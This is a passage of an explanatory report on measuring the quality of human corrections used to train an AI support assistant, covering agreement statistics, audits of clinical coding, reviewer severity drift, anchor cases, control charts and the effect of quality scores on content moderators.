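Pₑ = 2q(1 − q)

where q is the average share of cases that the workers mark as wrong. With q = 0.05, chance agreement is 0.095, and AC1 is 0.845 / 0.905 = 0.93.

The gap between 0.37 and 0.93 comes entirely from how the two measures estimate chance agreement. Kappa assumes that workers who were guessing would still say "fine" 95% of the time, so chance explains 90.5 percentage points of agreement, and the workers achieve 3.5 of the remaining 9.5. AC1 assumes that people guess only on hard cases and that a lopsided split of answers means few cases are hard. Chance therefore explains 9.5 points, and the workers achieve 84.5 of the remaining 90.5.

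For a company that wants workers to catch wrong drafts, 0.93 is far too flattering. At least one worker flagged 80 drafts, but they both flagged only 20 of these, or 25%. AC1 would hardly change if they had no flags in common. Suppose both say "fine" on 940 drafts, and each flags 30 that the other accepts:

| Statistic | 20 drafts flagged by both | None flagged by both |
|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | 94% | 94% |
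| Cohen's kappa | 0.37 | −0.03 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.37 | −0.03 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.93 | 0.94 |

AC1 rises slightly, although the workers now never agree that a draft is wrong. Medical researchers face the same problem with rare events. In *Honest and Reliable Evaluation and Expert Equivalence Testing*, Kljajic, O'Toole and colleagues (2025) studied software that detects seizures in newborns. One large dataset had about 50 times as much normal brain activity as seizure activity. The researchers recommend a version of kappa for comparing the software with several experts.

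Kappa can also be misleadingly low. In *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026), two raters agreed on 13 of 14 models for one attribute, yet kappa was 0.00 because nearly all the scores were identical. *ragR* (2026) notes that kappa is undefined if both raters give every case the same answer.

Kappa also depends on how common wrong drafts are. Suppose two workers each judge 95% of drafts correctly and make their mistakes independently. Their kappa is 0.81 if half the drafts are wrong, but only 0.45 if 5% are. A company therefore can't tell which group of workers is better by comparing kappa between its random sample and its hard cases, or between sites that handle different work.

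*Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) cites a warning by the statisticians Vach and Gerke that AC1 is based on a different model from kappa and so measures something else. Switching to AC1 therefore does not fix kappa's problems. A company should choose its statistic before it sees the results, or it will be tempted to report whichever looks better.

James recommends publishing a confidence interval with any agreement score. For the 1,000 drafts, the 95% interval for kappa runs from about 0.24 to 0.49, which is wide because so few drafts were flagged. James also cautions that labels such as "moderate" and "substantial" have no universally accepted thresholds. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports percent agreement alongside kappa and alpha because its labels are often lopsided. With two workers and two answers, publishing the four counts is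 even better, because anyone can calculate all of these statistics from them.

### Evidence from clinical coding

China's national trial of ICD-11, the latest international classification of diseases, measured both accuracy and agreement. In *Methodologies and key considerations for implementing the International Classification of Diseases-11th revision*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) compared the exam answers of 58 coders, each from a different hospital, on 25 cases. The coders took the exam after two days of online training, and experienced coders had settled the right answers in advance.

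The 58 coders gave the full correct answer 82.9% of the time and the right main code 92.2% of the time, with an alpha of 0.79. On the seven cases that needed only a main code, accuracy was 91.4% and alpha was 0.85. On the 18 that required coders to add details or combine codes, accuracy was 79.1% and alpha was 0.76.

Accuracy on single cases ranged from 15.5% to 100%, so the average is a poor guide to how well coders apply any particular rule. The published confidence interval for alpha, 0.788 to 0.796, is too narrow to reflect how much alpha might change with a different set of 25 cases. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy on real patient records could differ from exam accuracy.

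*Assessing the reliability of pediatric emergency medicine billing code assignment* (Park, McDonald and colleagues, 2023) used real records. Doctors at a children's emergency department in Vancouver gave each visit one of three billing codes according to its complexity. An auditor who could not see the doctors' choices then coded 150 of the visits from the records. The auditor's code matched the doctor's in 68.7% of these visits, and AC2 was 0.72.

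AC2 is a version of AC1 that gives partial credit for near misses. Here a code one level away from the auditor's counted as half right, so AC2 could be higher than percent agreement even after adjusting for chance. If all 47 disagreements were one level apart, agreement with partial credit would be 84%. For a company whose model learns from the exact code, the 68.7% exact agreement is more relevant.

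Park and colleagues call this agreement substantial and conclude that doctors assign the codes reliably. That seems generous, since there were only three codes and the doctor and the auditor chose different ones almost a third of the time. Poor records, which the auditor reported for seven visits, may explain some of the disagreement. In two of those visits, the auditor would have chosen the doctor's code if the record had contained the missing details. Scores for smaller groups of patients were very uncertain. For the 19 most urgent patients, AC2 was 0.26, with a confidence interval from −0.3 to 0.8. A company that wants results by rule and by site needs enough overlap cases for each.

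Error rates also don't show how much harm the errors do. *Coded data quality for Casemix payment* (Reid, Coote and colleagues, 2011) describes two audits covering 6,300 records from 55 Australian hospitals. The codes determined each patient's payment group, and so the hospital's funding. At one hospital, an estimated 5.6% of patients were in the wrong group, slightly below the 5.9% for the whole sample. Yet correcting its codes would have reduced its funding by nearly A$8 million, because coders had repeated one error many times in an expensive group.

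An audit of corrections should list the most frequent mistakes and their consequences as well as the overall error rate, because repeated errors change a model more than random ones do.

All of these audits depend on the auditor being right. When McKenzie and colleagues compare the original coders with their auditor, they deliberately use "concordance" or "agreement" instead of "correct" and "accuracy", because either the coder or the auditor could have made the mistake. Medical records are often incomplete or unclear, and two competent coders can read the same record differently. The original codes and the auditor's matched in about 89% of the 923 records, with a kappa of 0.82 for whether a record showed definite maltreatment, possible maltreatment or an accidental injury.

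Despite that high score, the auditor and the original coders disagreed widely about types of abuse. The auditor found psychological abuse in 25 cases, but the coders had recorded it in only two of them. Either the coders missed it or the auditor read too much into the records. Agreement figures can't show which, so someone has to adjudicate the cases and record the reason for each decision.

Auditors also disagree with one another. In *Development and Psychometric Validation of a Multidimensional Clinical Coding Quality Assessment Instrument* (Ningsih, Hartono and Hikmayani, 2026), two trained raters used a new audit form on the same Indonesian hospital records. Kappa ranged from 0.40 to 0.80 across the form's 11 items. It was only 0.51 for whether a diagnosis had the correct code, and 0.40 for whether the procedures chosen for payment were appropriate. The paper also reports a reliability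 score (Cronbach's alpha) of 0.98, but that measures how closely the form's items rise and fall together, not whether the raters agree.

### When people agree on the wrong answer

In the Chinese exam, one case was a stomach inflammation caused by another disease. Nine of the 58 coders entered the same incomplete answer, which left out the required code for the cause. Zhang and colleagues suspect that these coders thought they had finished because the coding software showed an exact match for the diagnosis. The nine coders agree perfectly with one another on this case, although all of them are wrong.

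*Agreement Is Not Quality* (Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues, 2026) tested more directly whether agreement is a good guide to quality. Three trained people and five AI models labelled 2,560 messages that teachers had sent to an AI platform, using a list of 72 codes for topics such as grading and lesson planning. A message could have several codes. Agreement was the number of codes that two coders both applied divided by the number that either applied, as with the 20 out of 80 flagged drafts above. It averaged 0.52 between two people and 0.30 between a person and a model.

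On the usual interpretation, the models did worse than the people. The researchers then had an education expert compare pairs of code sets for the same message without knowing who or what had produced them. In the 515 comparisons between a person and a model where the expert clearly preferred one set, the expert chose the person's codes 51.5% of the time and the model's 48.5%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

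The even split is an average over models with quite different results. The expert preferred Claude Opus 4.8 to the human coders in 58.8% of these comparisons, but Claude Haiku 4.5 in only 37.3%. The result shows that low agreement with people is weak evidence that a model's work is bad, but it doesn't show that every model can replace a trained coder.

High agreement between people was sometimes misleading too. For the code "Entire Lesson Planning", two human coders had an agreement score of 0.50, close to their average. When only one of the two code sets included this code, the expert agreed with including it 56% of the time if a model had applied it and 32% if a person had. Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues conclude that the people shared a habit of applying some codes too narrowly. The three had calibrated together for three rounds beforehand, which may have helped spread the habit. The expert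 strongly favoured the people on other codes, such as "Tiered Scaffolding" (adapting support to students' levels), where the figures were 27% for models and 86% for people.

This evidence is limited because the figures for single codes typically rest on about 18 comparisons and the study used only one expert. The researchers acknowledge that another expert might have sided with the human coders. So the study can't establish that the human coders were wrong, but it shows that an informed outsider can reject an interpretation on which trained coders agree. A refund rule has a clearer right answer than a list of teaching topics, so a company that asks somebody outside the group to look can find such errors more easily than the study could.

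### Expert review, repeat judgments and appeals

A company can check workers by having an expert judge their cases, by giving the same worker a case twice, or by counting the decisions that it reverses on appeal. Each method can find some errors at the refund company and miss others:

| Error | Expert review | Repeat judgment | Successful appeals |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tired worker reads 33 days as 23 and gives a refund | Yes, if the case is sampled | Usually | No, because the customer has no reason to appeal |
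| Workers at Site C refund loyal customers out of habit | Yes | No | No, for the same reason |
| Workers at Site B refuse refunds that the standard allows | Yes | No | Yes, if customers appeal |
| Everyone, including the experts, misreads the standard | No | No | Only if an outsider decides the appeal |

*Expert review* is the only one of the three that can measure accuracy across all kinds of decision. It can't detect errors the expert shares, or facts missing from the record. The company can reduce the first problem by having a second expert judge some cases independently. If the company uses the reviews to score workers, they may start trying to predict the reviewer's answer, as happened with Facebook's accuracy score for moderators.

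Expert review also requires checking many cases when there is no clear right answer. Liu, Wang and colleagues, whose model of careless annotators came up earlier, calculated how many preferences an expert would have to check to tell a careful annotator from a careless one. For three of four public datasets, it was about 100 to 500 per annotator, even with an ideal expert who knew how the whole population would vote. If each annotator produces 1,000 preferences a week and the company assesses everyone weekly, experts might as well do the annotation themselves, since they would have to check about 10% to 50% of it.

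*Repeat judgments* are their alternative, which they call self-consistency monitoring. The company puts some earlier cases back into a worker's queue and counts how often the two answers match. In their model, a worker judges a share η of cases carefully and answers the rest at random. Careful answers also vary a little, by an amount δ. The expected match rates are

with the worker's own earlier answer: ½ + η(1 − δ)/2

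with an expert's answer: ½ + ηc/2

where c measures how strongly the worker and the expert tend to favour the same reply. It is 1 if they always prefer the same one and 0 if their preferences are unrelated. Repeat judgments reveal more about carelessness per case when 1 − δ is greater than c.

Suppose the company wants to distinguish a worker who is always careful from one who is careful 80% of the time. On a matter of taste, the worker and the expert might each have an 80% chance of preferring the same draft, which makes c = 0.36. The always careful worker would then match the expert 68% of the time and the other worker 64.4%. The company would need roughly 1,900 cases to tell them apart with a 5% chance of error in either direction. If it uses repeated cases instead, with δ = 0.1, the match rates are 95% and 86%, and roughly 110 cases are enough.

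This advantage disappears when the standard gives a clear answer. If the worker and the expert would each choose that answer 98% of the time when careful, c is 0.92. Expert review is then slightly more informative than repeat judgments with δ = 0.1, and also tests accuracy. So repeat judgments are most useful for questions such as which of two acceptable replies reads better.

The method also can't detect a stable habit, such as always refunding loyal customers. A more serious problem is that the model treats careless answers as random, whereas a hurried support agent may send every draft unchanged. That agent would have a perfect match rate if the draft were the same both times. The company can guard against this by offering store credit in the first draft and a refund in the second. Workers who apply the rule should then reach the same outcome both times, unlike those who accept every draft.

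Repeated cases should be closed ones, so that no customer gets two answers, and should come late enough that workers don't remember them. If the standard has changed since the first answer, a different answer may be right.

*Successful appeals* can be used to measure errors without drawing a sample. *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, a theoretical paper from Meta (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026), applies this method to posts that a platform's automated system has removed. If the platform reverses a removal on the same evidence and under the same policy, it has conceded that the removal was wrong. The number of reversals, R, is therefore a minimum for the number of wrongful removals. This minimum holds even though people who appeal are not typical of everyone whose posts are removed. If fewer people appeal, the minimum is lower but still valid.

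Some reversals are not real concessions, for example when a reviewer restores a post out of goodwill. If ε is the largest plausible share of these, and D is the number of removals, the platform has missed its target when

(1 − ε)R / D > b

where b is the error rate it had promised in advance not to exceed. In the paper's example, a platform removes a million posts, reverses 47,000 of the removals and has a limit of 3%. The conceded error rate is 4.7%. The platform would have missed its target unless more than 36.2% of the reversals were not real concessions. It could also reach this conclusion early, once about 64% of the successful appeals had come in.

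Every reversal must belong to one of the removals counted in D. If the platform compares all reversals made in March with all removals made in March, some of the reversals will be of February's removals and the calculation fails. Agarwal and colleagues think mismatched records are the most likely explanation when the check indicates a problem, so a company should rule this out first.

A low number of reversals doesn't show that few removals were wrong. People may not know that they can appeal, or may not bother, and a platform can lower the number by rejecting more appeals. If only 2% of removals are eligible for appeal, reversals can never show that the error rate exceeded a 3% limit. Appeal reviewers may also misread the policy in the same way as the original system. Appeals against removals can't reveal harmful posts that the platform left up, but confirmed user reports provide a similar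 minimum for those.

The refund company could count refusals that it reverses when customers complain. But that count may include many correct refusals, because support teams often give a refund to end an argument even when the standard doesn't require one. The company would need to record these goodwill refunds separately. It should also avoid training only on appealed cases, since nearly all of them would train the assistant to refund more.

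The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that platforms reversed almost 50 million decisions about users' content or accounts in two years under the EU's Digital Services Act. *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) reports that this was around 30% of the 165 million decisions that users contested through the platforms' own procedures. The 30% covers only contested decisions, so it is not an error rate for moderation as a whole.

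Users in the EU can also take a dispute to an independent body. In the first half of 2025, these bodies reviewed more than 1,800 disputes and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed, according to European Commission figures that Agarwal and colleagues cite. People presumably pursue the cases they think they can win, so this figure too overstates the overall error rate. But it shows that a platform's own appeal reviewers can uphold decisions that an outsider finds wrong.

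## Separating drift in the workers from change in the AI system

Agreement and accuracy figures describe workers' judgments at one point in time. Over a year, workers' standards can drift while engineers retrain the assistant, rewrite its prompts and move it to newer models. If workers start giving the assistant lower scores, either it has got worse or they have become stricter. The company needs to know which, because it would roll back an update in the first case and recalibrate the workers in the second.

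### How a new reviewer can look like a worse system

Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, treat every score as a sum:

score = state of the system + reviewer's severity + noise

The state is how good the system is in a given period. Severity is a fixed amount that a reviewer adds to every score, so a harsh reviewer has a negative severity in this equation. Noise covers slips and the difficulty of the particular case.

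Averaging many scores removes most of the noise but not the effect of reviewers' severity. The average score for a period is the system's state plus the reviewers' average severity, weighted by the share of cases each reviewer scored. If those shares change, the average score changes even if the system doesn't.

Suppose Ana scores the refund assistant's replies out of 100 in March, and they average 70. By June the replies are better and would average 75 if Ana scored them all, but Ben now scores half of them, and he scores 10 points lower than she would. The June average is 75 − 0.5 × 10 = 70, and the company wrongly concludes that the assistant has not improved. If the assistant had stayed the same, the average would have fallen to 65, and the company might have rolled back a harmless update. The share of drafts that workers edit can mislead in the same way when a stricter contractor takes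 over some of the work.

### Why reviewers need to overlap

Suppose Ana scores every reply in March and leaves, and Ben scores every reply in June. The averages are 70 and 65. The assistant may have become 5 points worse while Ben is exactly as strict as Ana, or it may have become 5 points better while Ben marks 10 points lower than Ana would. Both explanations fit the scores, and scoring more replies would not help to choose between them.

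If Ana stays and both of them score replies in June, the company can tell a difference between the scorers from a change in the assistant. Ana's June average is 75 and Ben's is 65. They are scoring the same assistant in the same month, so the 10-point gap means Ben scores more severely. Ana's average rose from 70 to 75, so the assistant improved by 5 points, provided that her standards didn't change.

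The company can compare two reviewers even if they never scored replies in the same period. If Ben and a third reviewer, Cal, both score replies in September, it can compare Cal with Ana through Ben. Zhang and Esposito prove that this works whenever the network is connected, meaning that shared periods link every reviewer to every other, directly or through colleagues. Labour economists rely on the same argument when they use people who change jobs to separate the effects of workers and employers on pay. Replacing a whole team at once breaks the network, and no calculation can then put the scores from before and after on one scale.

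A long chain of comparisons is also less precise than a short one. If each comparison between two reviewers has a standard error of 2 points, comparing two reviewers through a third has a standard error of √(2² + 2²), or about 2.8 points, and a chain of four comparisons has a standard error of 4 points. Keeping at least one reviewer throughout avoids much of this added error.

Overlap is most informative when two people judge the same case. Zhang and Esposito's reviewers scored different cases from the same batch, which is cheaper but works only if no reviewer tends to get harder cases. If Site C handles all the German requests, as in the earlier example, its workers could look harsh only because those requests are harder.

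### The many-facet Rasch model

Adding a fixed amount for severity works well enough on a 100-point scale. It works less well for a pass or fail, or a score from 1 to 4, because a harsh reviewer can't go below the lowest mark. Exam researchers usually use the many-facet Rasch model instead, in which the "facets" are the things that affect a score, such as the candidate, the question and the rater. *Linking essay-writing tests using many-facet models and neural automated essay scoring* gives its standard form, which is equivalent to

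ln(Pₖ / Pₖ₋₁) = 1.7 × (θⱼ − βᵢ − βᵣ − dₖ)

Here Pₖ is the chance that a rater gives score k, and Pₖ₋₁ is the chance of score k − 1. Candidate j has ability θⱼ, question i has difficulty βᵢ, and rater r has severity βᵣ, which is now positive for a harsh rater. The term dₖ is the extra difficulty of moving up from score k − 1 to score k, and 1.7 is a scaling constant. In a feedback programme, the "candidate" could be a version of the assistant and the "question" a type of request.

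Suppose reviewers only pass or fail replies, and the type of request has a difficulty of 0. When the assistant has an ability of 1, a reviewer with a severity of 0 passes 85% of replies and one with a severity of 1 passes 50%. After an update raises the assistant's ability to 2, they pass 97% and 85%. Neither reviewer has changed, and their severities still differ by 1 on the model's scale, but they seem to have converged because the gap between their pass rates has shrunk from 35 points to 12.

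The basic model assumes that each rater's severity stays the same. Uto (2022), in *A Bayesian many-facet Rasch model with Markov modeling for rater severity drift*, gives each rater a separate severity for every period, such as an hour or a day, and links each period to the one before:

βᵣₜ ~ Normal(βᵣ,ₜ₋₁, σᵣ)

A rater's severity in period t is probably close to their severity in the previous period. σᵣ measures how much it tends to change between periods, so a rater with a σᵣ near zero is stable. Earlier models estimated each period separately, which wastes information if a rater who was harsh on Monday is usually harsh on Tuesday. Uto found that linking the periods made the estimates more accurate.

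The analyst has to specify beforehand how much drift to expect. Uto's default allows for little drift, with a typical σᵣ of about 0.14 on a scale where raters' starting severities have a standard deviation of 1. This suits gradual drift, but if a manager at Site B tells everyone on a Monday to refuse more refunds, the model will tend to spread the jump over the neighbouring weeks unless it has plenty of data from each week.

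*Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin, 2026) presents a newer version that accounts for changes in a rater's judgment within a sequence of cases. A rater can judge a case more harshly or more leniently because the one before it was good, and can become better or worse at telling good cases from bad ones as the sequence goes on. The model does not include drift in a rater's general severity, so it complements Uto's.

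The model was tested on smell ratings from a random sample of 100 people who had each rated ten odours. On average, the raters got better at distinguishing between odours as they went along. The model's measure of this rose from about 0.86 at the first odour to 1.10 around the eighth or ninth, then fell to 1.05. The evidence that one odour affected the rating of the next was weak, and even for raters with large estimated effects, the uncertainty range included zero.

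The full model scored 9,646 on a measure of predictive fit where lower is better. Without the effects of case order, it scored 9,660, and an older model scored about 11,160. Most of the improvement therefore came from allowing for particular raters' reactions to particular odours and for differences between odours on each question, while case order added little. A company with limited time should probably estimate severity by rater and by rule before it looks for effects of case order.

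### An AI interviewer and its two main reviewers

Zhang and Esposito applied the simpler equation to Zara, an AI system that conducts video job interviews for micro1, a company that recruits people for AI training and other remote work. Between March and August 2026, reviewers scored 2,611 recordings of real interviews in 14 batches, about two weeks apart. The researchers also had the company's code history and payroll figures, so micro1 evidently cooperated.

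The scoring form covered nine areas, including latency (how long Zara takes to respond), speech pacing, conversation structure and whether the video froze. The researchers averaged the nine scores into one index and expressed it in standard deviations. Reviewer A scored part or all of every batch and worked alone until 21 May. Reviewer B then joined and scored roughly half of each later batch. A third reviewer scored only 47 recordings in one batch.

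Within the same batches, Reviewer B's scores averaged 0.79 standard deviations below Reviewer A's. The batch alone explained only 1.4% of the variation in scores, while the batch and reviewer together explained 16.2%. Raw scores rose by only 0.002 standard deviations a month, but after adjustment for the reviewers they rose by 0.102. Over the whole period, the adjusted and smoothed index rose by 0.53.

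The improvement disappeared from the raw average between 9 May and 10 August because the mix of reviewers changed. Reviewer B scored none of the first batch and 112 of the 260 recordings (43%) in the last, which lowered the average by 0.43 × 0.79 = 0.34.

| Part of the change | Standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Adjusted change in the system | +0.48 |
| Change in who was scoring | −0.34 |
| Change in the raw average | +0.13 |

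(The parts add up to 0.14 because of rounding.)

Adding the same amount to all of Reviewer B's scores to correct for severity would make some of the results worse, because Reviewer B was not equally severe in every area. Reviewer B scored 1.40 standard deviations lower than Reviewer A on latency, but only 0.13 lower on conversation structure. The two also disagreed about pacing and audio quality, but largely agreed about freezes, interruptions and whether sound and picture matched. The gap was larger when reviewers had to judge degree, such as how long a pause is too long, than when they had to report whether something had happened. Despite giving lower scores, Reviewer B was 2.2 percentage points less likely to report a critical failure, such as a dropped call.

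This gives another reason to write rules about things that workers can check.

The index also concealed changes that went in different directions. After a large update on 12 April, the index rose by 0.20 standard deviations, but the rate of critical failures rose by 4.7 percentage points. An engineer who saw only the index would have had no reason to look for a problem. Both comparisons are imprecise because each uses only four batches, and a defect that let a second recording overwrite the first may have caused some of the apparent failures.

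Reviewers scored these interviews to evaluate the system, and nobody used the scores to train it. They worked from recordings, so no candidate was waiting for an answer. Frontline corrections come from many more people, who work in a hurry and usually see a draft first, so the effect of their severity could be larger or smaller. But a change in who gives the scores can shift any average, including one based on frontline corrections.

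Zhang and Esposito recommend giving part of every batch to two reviewers, having at least one reviewer work on all the batches, and estimating each reviewer's severity within batches before reporting a trend. They would also treat each new version of an AI judge as a new reviewer.

### When everyone drifts together

Overlap between reviewers can reveal that one has drifted relative to another. The gap between Reviewers A and B varied between 0.53 and 0.90 standard deviations from batch to batch, more than chance would explain. But overlap cannot reveal drift that all the reviewers share, no matter how many there are. If Ana and Ben both become 5 points harsher, Ana's average falls from 75 to 70 and Ben's from 65 to 60. The gap between them is still 10, and both sets of scores look exactly as they would if the assistant had become 5 points worse.

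Zhang and Esposito acknowledge this but assume it did not happen, which they consider plausible because the scoring form and the reviewers stayed the same. The trend was similar, at 0.124 standard deviations a month, when they used only Reviewer A's scores. That check guards against errors in the adjustment for Reviewer B, but not against drift in Reviewer A's own standards.

The timing gives some reason for doubt. The largest jump in the adjusted index, 0.34 standard deviations, came between the batches of 21 May and 1 June. The company had logged no update to the live system for several weeks, but Reviewer B had just joined. The researchers suggest that the April update took time to have its full effect, that somebody made an unlogged change, or that the mix of candidates shifted. Another possibility, which the scores can't rule out, is that Reviewer A became more lenient on some points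 after comparing notes with Reviewer B.

An outcome that doesn't depend on reviewers can help show whether the system changed. From May to September, support tickets about interviews fell by about 10% a month relative to tickets about technical issues, and by about 7% a month relative to the number of interviews. This suggests that the system improved. But tickets per interview rose in June and July before they fell, which doesn't fit a sudden improvement in late May. A growing share of candidates was also arriving without a referral, and they may complain more readily, so the tickets aren't conclusive either.

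### Anchor cases

A more direct remedy is to keep some cases fixed. An anchor case is one that people judge again at intervals, with the customer's message, the AI's draft and the order record exactly as they were the first time. Since nothing in the case has changed, a change in the average judgment must come from the people judging it or from their conditions of work. If the same people also score live cases, then

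change in the system = change in live scores − change in anchor scores

Suppose reviewers' average score for live replies rises from 70 to 76, and their average for the anchors rises from 62 to 66. The reviewers have become 4 points more lenient, and the assistant has improved by only 2. This assumes that live requests haven't become easier and that reviewers have drifted equally on live replies and anchors. The anchors should therefore cover the same types of request as the live work, in roughly the same proportions.

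Anchors also connect people who would otherwise never judge the same thing. In the odour data that Mignemi and colleagues used, different groups smelled different sets of odours, but every set included the same two anchors. The refund company could link its German and English work by translating some requests and their drafts. Somebody would have to check that the translations present the same problem, because a polite request can easily become abrupt in translation.

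The company needs to hide the anchors among live cases, since workers who recognise a test will take more care over it. It can tell workers that their queue includes test cases without saying which. The software should update the dates so that a March order doesn't stand out in September, while keeping the number of days between delivery and request the same. As with other repeated cases, the worker's reply must not reach the customer.

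Workers eventually remember some of the cases. A worker who recognises the kettle that went to a neighbour may repeat their earlier answer, which makes their standards look steadier than they are. To catch this, the company can compare workers who have seen an anchor before with workers who have not. If the first group answers much faster, or keeps giving the old answer while the second group moves away from it, the company should retire that anchor.

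Anchors should be replaced only a few at a time, with the old and new ones used side by side for a while. Replacing them all at once would create the same problem as replacing every reviewer at once. A random sample of ordinary cases from the starting period is a good source of new anchors. Most current workers have never seen these cases, and each case already has a judgment from that time.

An anchor doesn't need a settled right answer if it is only used to detect changes in workers' judgments. If experts have settled the answer, the company can also tell whether workers are moving towards the standard or away from it. When the standard changes, the affected anchors need a new baseline.

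### A simple control chart

Workers' judgments of anchors will vary from week to week even if nobody drifts. Factories handle this kind of variation with control charts, which plot a measurement over time between two limits. A point outside the limits prompts an investigation.

Suppose workers at the refund company make 100 anchor judgments a week, and during a stable starting period they gave refunds in 40% of them. The standard error for one week is

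√(0.40 × 0.60 / 100) = 4.9 percentage points

The usual limits are three standard errors on either side of the average, so here they are 40% ± 14.7 points, or about 25% and 55%. If workers give refunds in 58 of the 100 anchors one week, somebody should find out why, but 47 is within the limits and needs no explanation.

With limits this wide, chance alone puts a point outside them about once in 370 weeks on any one chart. But a company that keeps separate charts for ten rules at three sites gets 30 new points every week, so it should expect a false alarm about every 12 weeks. The first response to an alarm should be to look at the cases, not to discipline anyone.

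With wide limits, moderate drift takes longer to detect. If workers' true refund rate on the anchors moves from 40% to 50%, the measured rate has only about an 18% chance of crossing the upper limit each week, so detection takes five or six weeks on average. Pooling four weeks of judgments narrows the limits to about 33% and 47% and would detect the same drift about 85% of the time.

The formula is only a starting point. The weekly rate may vary less than calculated if many anchors have obvious answers, or more if workers who share a manager change their answers together. After a few months, the company should set the limits from how much the rate has varied.

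The chart is most useful next to a chart of live cases:

| Anchor cases | Live cases | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Steady | Changed | The AI system or the mix of requests has changed |
| Changed | Changed by a similar amount | The workers have drifted |
| Changed | Steady | The workers have drifted, and a change in the system or the requests has hidden it |

Each agreement figure should cover only its own period, because a running total can hide a recent fall. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* points this out for the Setswana labelling project described earlier. Kappa for the last batch was only 0.60, but the running total for all batches ended at 0.76, which still counts as "excellent" by the usual thresholds. The judgments themselves also had to be measured, because working speed did not show when agreement changed. The annotators sped up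 from about 20 seconds a tweet to under 9, but they sped up most while agreement was stable, and agreement fell most after their speed had levelled off.

How often to measure the AI system depends on how quickly it changes. Zhang and Esposito describe the uncertainty about its state, h weeks after the last batch, as

variance = P + qh

where P is the uncertainty just after the batch and q is how much variance each week of unrecorded change adds. For Zara, a typical week's unrecorded change was 0.086 standard deviations, so q is about 0.0074. After roughly five weeks without a new batch, the uncertainty was as large as the effect of the biggest update. That figure could plausibly be anywhere from one week to 21, since it rests on 14 batches and a few sudden jumps.

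As a rule of thumb, the best interval between batches in their model is proportional to √(cost of a batch / q). If the system changes four times as fast, as measured by q, the company should measure it twice as often.

### How much raters drift in practice

Quellmalz (1980), in *Problems in Stabilizing the Judgment Process*, separates two kinds of drift among exam raters. Raters may move away from the agreed criteria during a scoring session, or they may apply different criteria from one session to another. A company can look for drift within a session by comparing anchors from the beginning and end of a shift, and for drift between sessions by comparing them across weeks.

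Several studies have found that both trained and experienced raters can be inconsistent over time. *Rater Drift in Constructed Response Scoring via Latent Class Signal Detection Theory* (Park, 2011) reviews three of them. Lunz and Stahl (1990) found significant instability in two of three grading periods for essays and oral exams. Myford (1991) found that people judging dramatic performances became more or less severe over a month, whatever their expertise. Congdon and McQueen (2000) found that trained raters' severity differed on each of seven days of marking.

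Workers at different sites may not settle into one standard as they gain experience. *Trends in Classroom Observation Scores* (Casabianca, Lockwood and McCaffrey, 2015) found that people who scored school lessons did not converge on a common level of severity over nearly two years. Their drift was largest in the first days of scoring, but it continued throughout, and the differences between raters grew.

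*The longitudinal stability of rating characteristics in an EFL examination* (2020) followed the raters of a national English writing exam from 2002 to 2014. Individual raters' severity and consistency changed over time, so one year's results did not reliably predict the next year's. The group became more stable when its members stayed, but its standards shifted when many left and many newcomers arrived.

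Other research suggests that drift hardly matters. Measurement Incorporated's *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* (2019) summarises work by the testing company's own researchers, who compared raters' scores with experts' scores for the same answers over three years of a school exam used in several American states. Maths scoring was fairly stable. Raters became slightly harsher on short English answers and some qualities of essays, but moderately more lenient on other essay qualities. The combined effect on students' final results was less than one point, on scales that span 432 to 582 points.

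These findings are compatible because the first group of studies tested whether raters' severity changed, while the last measured how much the changes affected a final result. A student's result combines many answers, so a harsher rater on one question can offset a more lenient rater on another. In the multi-state exam, some of the drift also went in opposite directions.

As with slips and shared habits, how much drift cancels out depends on whether workers drift separately or together. If 100 workers each drift by a random amount, typically 10 points, the average moves by about 1 point. If all the workers at Site C drift 10 points in the same direction, the average moves by 5.5 points, because they make 55% of the corrections. Exam raters who work on shared questions under common supervision are better placed to avoid this shared drift than contractors whose managers have different targets.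 The reassuring exam results therefore apply best to a company whose workers drift independently.

Some programmes also correct for drift. In simulations, Park found that changes in raters' severity had very little effect on how accurately a statistical model sorted essays into score categories. Changes in how well raters could tell good essays from bad ones mattered more. This makes sense, because a rater who becomes harsher on every essay still ranks them in the same order, and the model can estimate the shift and remove it. The model can't recover differences between essays that the rater has stopped noticing.

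Similarly, a company can adjust for a support agent who has become slightly too strict about refunds, but not for one who has started to send every draft unread. If engineers train the assistant on raw corrections without adjusting for the extra strictness, the assistant will learn it too.

The English exam study is probably the closest to frontline work in one respect, because contractors often replace many people at once. Each time, the company loses its most stable group of workers and the overlap it needs to measure the new group. It can reduce this problem by having departing workers and their replacements judge the same anchor cases before the old group leaves.

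## How pay, quotas and quality scores distort corrections

Workers may also judge cases differently because their decisions affect their pay or job security. At the refund company, if a manager watches refund totals or closing times, a worker can please the manager by misapplying the standard. Many employers use quality scores to counter this pressure. But a score that measures agreement with an auditor gives workers a reason to submit the answer they expect the auditor to choose, even when they think it is wrong.

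### Accuracy scores at a Facebook contractor

In 2019, about 1,000 people moderated Facebook posts in Phoenix, Arizona, for the contractor Cognizant. *The Trauma Floor* (Newton, 2019) describes their working conditions, drawing on interviews with a dozen current and former employees.

A moderator there made about 1,500 decisions a week. Facebook picked 50 or 60 of them at random, and a Cognizant auditor judged those posts again. Full-time Facebook staff then checked some of the auditors' decisions. The moderator's "accuracy" was the share of decisions that the auditors agreed with. A moderator who removed the right post for the wrong reason lost a point. Facebook set a target of 95%, and moderators who fell below it risked losing their jobs. The site usually scored in the high 80s or low 90s.

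As one moderator pointed out, if he and the auditor both allowed an obvious heroin sale, the score would count his decision as correct.

The weekly sample was also too small for this target. Suppose an auditor would agree with exactly 95% of a moderator's decisions. With 55 audits, the moderator meets the target with two disagreements (96.4%) but misses it with three (94.5%). The chance of two or fewer is

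0.95⁵⁵ + 55 × 0.05 × 0.95⁵⁴ + 1,485 × 0.05² × 0.95⁵³ = 0.477

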